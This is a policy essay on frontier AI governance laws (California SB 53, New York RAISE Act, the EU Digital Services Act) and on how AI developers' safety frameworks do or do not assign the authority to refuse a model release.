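
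### What the American laws ask for

California's SB 53 covers "large frontier developers", companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a framework describing its approach to ten topics. The ninth is "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes" (AGORA's unofficial copy of the text, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Another is how the company reviews its risk assessments when it decides to release a model or use it extensively internally, but the company doesn't have to name who decides. The only structure the law requires is an anonymous reporting channel for staff.

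New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its amended text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeats the ten topics almost word for word but requires developers to describe them "in detail". It does not provide for an internal reporting channel.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in *SB 53* (2025) that California's bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures. A developer whose chief executive makes every decision alone could arguably cover the ninth topic by saying so. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) scored the law against ten governance principles and found only partial or vague alignment.

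New York's Act, like SB 53, also lets the state fine a developer that breaks its own framework. This gives a company's promises some legal weight, but it also rewards vagueness. For example, the chief executives of two developers might each release a model despite a written objection from the head of safety. If the first developer had published a rule that only the board may reverse the head of safety, and the second had published a statement that senior leaders consider the safety evidence, the attorney general could sue the first but probably not the second. The first developer had the better rule, but a cautious lawyer would recommend the second's wording.

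DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's guide, ends with seven steps for companies to consider. They include assessing risks, keeping records, setting up systems to detect incidents, and negotiating a less frequent schedule for sending risk summaries to the state. None of the seven addresses who may approve or refuse a model, which is a reasonable omission in legal advice because the law doesn't require companies to settle that question.

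### OpenAI's answer to the law

OpenAI describes its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, as "focused on specific regulatory obligations". The framework makes precise commitments where the law sets precise requirements. SB 53 requires a review at least once a year and publication of any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. OpenAI promises an assessment at least every 12 months and a published record of material changes within 30 days.

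OpenAI's document is vague where the law is vague. The part on who is responsible for managing risk takes up about 130 words of its 20 pages, while the levels of dangerous capability take up four pages. OpenAI says that two of its companies maintain "internal governance structures and practices designed to meet the requirements of applicable laws", which adds little to the ninth topic in California's law.

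OpenAI doesn't appear to have broken any rule by writing it this way. Its lawyers oversee changes to the framework, which makes sense for a document that exists to satisfy statutes. Material changes go to the board's safety committee "for oversight", but the framework doesn't say that the committee must approve them. If SB 53 had required the name or job title of whoever can refuse a release, OpenAI would probably have supplied it. The EU's Commitment 8 covers roles, but OpenAI has published only a summary of its response.

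### Why lawmakers settled for documents

Legislators copied an existing practice. SB 53's opening findings describe published frameworks as an industry best practice that the major developers had adopted voluntarily, and the reporting as inconsistent. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write frameworks and with seeing the idea become law in both states. Frameworks are easy to copy because anyone can download several and compare them in an afternoon.

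That partly supports the explanation that documents are easier to see, but lawmakers can decide what companies must show. US stock exchanges and regulators already make listed companies name the members of their audit committees. New York's Act requires each large developer to file a statement listing its business names, addresses, some of its owners and three people whom officials can contact. Lawmakers could also have required developers to name the person who has the authority to refuse a release.

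Bargaining over these laws explains more of the lag. SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have required yearly outside audits and the ability to shut a model down completely. SB 53 was much narrower, and its sponsors made further concessions to opponents. By the committee's account, they dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. They also let developers send the state confidential summaries of their risk assessments of internal models instead of publishing the assessments. They kept the duty to write and publish a framework.

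Two industry groups still opposed the bill, while Anthropic supported it. New York's final duties were also lighter than those the legislature first passed. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry. So part of the reason the laws mainly require documents is that companies objected least to them.

Several of the firmest structures inside the companies exist because outsiders insisted on them, which also fits the view that executives are reluctant to give up power. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release. Alphabet's compliance committee came from a shareholder lawsuit, and Meta's privacy committee came from a federal order.

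Anthropic's founders did create a trust that can outvote them on the board, which is an exception. Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, call the trust "genuinely innovative", but object that its governing agreement isn't public and that trustees serve only one-year terms, which would make a stubborn trustee easy to replace. Yoshino and Lemos both sit on Meta's Oversight Board, which is another exception. Meta set it up voluntarily, and it has bound the company in more than 200 decisions. But those decisions concern whether particular posts stay up, and Meta's executives may have been glad to hand them to someone else. They would give up far more by handing over the decision to release a flagship model.

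### How much the race explains

Gomez and colleagues warn that competition can speed up deployment and reduce spending on safety, and the companies say much the same, but pressure to move quickly does not seem to be the main reason for the delay. If it were, developers should have avoided the slowest checks and accepted the quick ones. Instead, they commission outside tests of their models, which Gomez and colleagues rate as the costliest and most disruptive kind of check, but show little sign of using the cheap, quick audits of who makes decisions.

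Organisations that aren't competing to train the most capable model have the same gap. Mastercard's AI council, like the committees at many ordinary companies, has no publicly known power to refuse a project.

The race between AI developers makes executives more reluctant to share power. An auditor who interviews staff for 20 days doesn't threaten a launch date, but an official who can refuse the launch might delay it by three months. Executives in a race mainly fear that a check might actually constrain them, so it is hard to separate competition from reluctance to share power as explanations for the lag.

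### What researchers found when they could ask

Gomez and colleagues write that internal assurance has received "comparatively little attention" next to outside evaluations and safety frameworks. Researchers study what they have access to, and few can attend developers' release meetings.

A shortage of research is a poor excuse for the companies, however. The Three Lines Model was already common in other industries when developers began writing safety frameworks, and Stelling and colleagues found that rivals had published better governance provisions that any company could have copied. Experts probably had more influence on lawmakers than on companies. SB 53 implements the recommendations of a working group that California's governor convened after vetoing the earlier bill, and the committee describes the law as relying on transparency.

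For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 practitioners in industry about making AI systems fairer and more accountable. They found that companies often acted only after outside pressure and that nobody was clearly accountable for the work. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali and colleagues (2023) interviewed technology workers responsible for putting ethics policies into practice. They found that product launches took priority, managers rewarded measurable results, and frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships that ethics staff relied on. Staff who raised a problem took most of the risk themselves.

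Both studies are several years old and mostly concern harms such as bias, so people who test whether models can help with pathogens may have more influence now. The studies also rely on small groups of people who agreed to talk, so they can't show how common these problems were. But OpenAI has since reorganised or dissolved several safety teams, so the finding about reorganisations still seems relevant.

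Ali and colleagues describe the companies' policies, practices and results as "decoupled". The idea goes back to the sociologists Meyer and Rowan, who argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organisations adopt formal structures partly because others expect a respectable organisation to have them. A school or hospital with the expected offices and procedures finds it easier to get money and trust. But those procedures may not suit the daily work, so managers keep the two apart and avoid inspecting the work too closely. Meyer and Rowan thought this was most likely where results are hard to judge, and a model's safety is very hard to judge.

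Their essay presents a theory without testing it, but the theory implies that AI developers will produce whatever outsiders check, which means written frameworks at first and committees once outsiders start counting those. Developers could do both without changing who makes decisions.

Organisations can also start enforcing rules they had ignored. Hallett (2010), in *The Myth Incarnate*, studied an elementary school where a new principal began enforcing accountability rules that teachers had long treated as a formality. The teachers were upset, and their work changed. A regulator or a new head of safety could likewise start enforcing a neglected safety framework, which is a reason to write detailed frameworks even if nobody follows them at first.

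### The case for putting outside rules first

A company's leaders can usually abolish a safety committee they created. They have the strongest reason to weaken it when its decisions would hurt the business, which is also when it matters most. Internal reforms therefore depend on executives' goodwill when that goodwill is weakest. A law applies regardless of their goodwill, and it also binds their competitors.

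Anthropic is the clearest example. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's first scaling policy, from September 2023, committed it to pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of danger. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models". Version 3.0 removed the commitment on 24 February 2026.

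GovAI summarises Anthropic's main justification as a collective action problem, in which a company that slows down alone falls behind while its rivals' models remain just as dangerous. In a statement to Business Insider, which Firstpost relayed, Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic has largely replaced firm barriers with arguments that it considers reasonable. But even a reader who accepts Anthropic's reasons should conclude that the industry needs a law. If a company can't keep a burdensome promise while its rivals make none, reorganising that company won't solve the problem. Version 3.0 opens with Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry and has an appendix of commitments that relate to competitors.

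Voluntary reform can also take the place of law. On the day the companies signed the Accord, the US vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). An official who wants to avoid regulation can point to the Accord's committees and auditors as proof that it isn't needed.

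### What outside rules need inside a company

Outside rules only work if somebody inside the company can carry them out. In New York, a developer will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident after it concludes that one has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe one has. California allows 15 days. Before the Hugging Face break-in, a warning that OpenAI's responders had investigated hadn't reached the leaders in charge of incidents after eight days. Those events may not have met either law's definition of a critical incident, which mostly requires actual injury or a materially higher risk of catastrophe. But a company with the same delay between staff and leaders could miss New York's deadline by five days without anyone intending to hide anything.

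Legislation is also slow. SB 53 became law less than nine months after its introduction, according to the dates in Plural's *SB 53* (2025), but California had already spent most of 2024 on the bill that the governor vetoed. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and the governor signed it that December and signed amendments in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act will take effect about 18 months after the legislature passed it, which is long enough for about five major releases at one every 110 days. The state's first annual report on incidents isn't due until 2028.

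Companies can act much faster. Anthropic published four versions of its scaling policy in its first 29 months and four more between February and May 2026. That speed lets a company respond to a new danger within weeks, but also drop an old promise just as quickly.

Laws are also not permanent. DWT notes that the California and New York laws could be prime targets of a presidential order that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws, and California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it.

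Anthropic's rewrite even gives some reason to work on structure. The company dropped the promise to pause but kept the Responsible Scaling Officer, though both date from the policy's first version. Deleting a sentence about a hypothetical future is easier than abolishing a post that someone holds. However, the officer didn't prevent the change, and under the current policy would help propose any further change.

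The argument for outside rules is therefore a strong objection to relying on promises or on committees that the chief executive can dissolve at will, but it doesn't count against structures that the law requires.

### Laws that order a structure

The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 shows how such a law can work, though it governs online platforms, not AI models. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must have a compliance function that is independent of their operations and has enough authority and resources. An independent senior manager runs it and reports directly to the company's management body. The company must give regulators that manager's name and can't remove them without the management body's approval. It must also pay for a yearly independent audit.

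| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty on internal governance | Describe the company's practices | Describe them in detail | Set up an independent compliance function |
| Person the regulator can name | None | Three contact people | Head of compliance |
| Staff's route to the top | Directors see anonymous reports every quarter | None | Head of compliance reports directly |
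| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | 6% of yearly worldwide revenue |

For a company with $500 million in revenue, the smallest that the American laws fully cover, a 6% fine would be $30 million.

Developers could hardly call such a rule unworkable. Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Alibaba all run services that fall under these duties, as does X, the social network in the same corporate group as xAI. Each should already have a head of compliance for its platform, and a law could require a similar post for frontier models.

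The model has weaknesses, though. The head of compliance can warn the company's leaders but can't stop a product, and at a company like Meta the chief executive controls who sits on the board that hears the warning. The European Commission's first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, concerned misleading account badges, a poor advertising archive and researchers' access to data. Officials can see all three from outside, so regulators may find the visible duties easier to enforce. The banks that Dodd-Frank forced to improve their risk committees became no safer than banks that already complied.

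An AI version would also need to let the head of safety hold a model until the board decides, and to require the company to tell the regulator whenever someone overrules or dismisses that person. Companies would surely resist both, as they resisted SB 53's audits. The duty to notify might be easier to pass because it leaves the decision with the company. The National Law Review suggests that a requirement for effective controls and independent testing may stay relevant longer than technical rules about how to build a model, which could also help persuade lawmakers.

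### Whether the summer of 2026 ended the neglect

The Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic's incidents changed what companies talk about. Earlier frameworks mostly described which dangers a developer would measure, whereas the Accord's signatories promised to set up particular bodies. Anthropic and OpenAI have also changed how people work. Both have let outside evaluators in, and OpenAI has written rules on who must escalate an alert.

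Most of the other responses were technical measures, such as better monitors, stricter network blocks and faster ways to cut off a model. They may well prevent more harm in the next few months than any committee would. But the same executives still decide when the safeguards are good enough.

The Accord, which most signatories have yet to put into practice, fits Meyer and Rowan's theory well because it is a one-page list of bodies that outsiders can count. A company could meet every deadline in the December timetable that CNA reported while its executives kept all their decision-making power.

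New York could soon learn more about who controls releases at AI developers. Once the RAISE Act takes effect, a large developer can't build or offer a frontier model in the state without a current statement on file with the Department of Financial Services, which decides what information the statement must contain. The department already makes the banks and insurers it supervises appoint a chief information security officer who reports to the board in writing at least once a year, so it has experience with rules about company structure. It could ask each AI developer who may refuse a release, who may overrule that person, and when this last happened. Developers might object that the question goes beyond a transparency law, and the department might keep the answers confidential, but each company would have to name someone or admit that nobody has the power to refuse a release.
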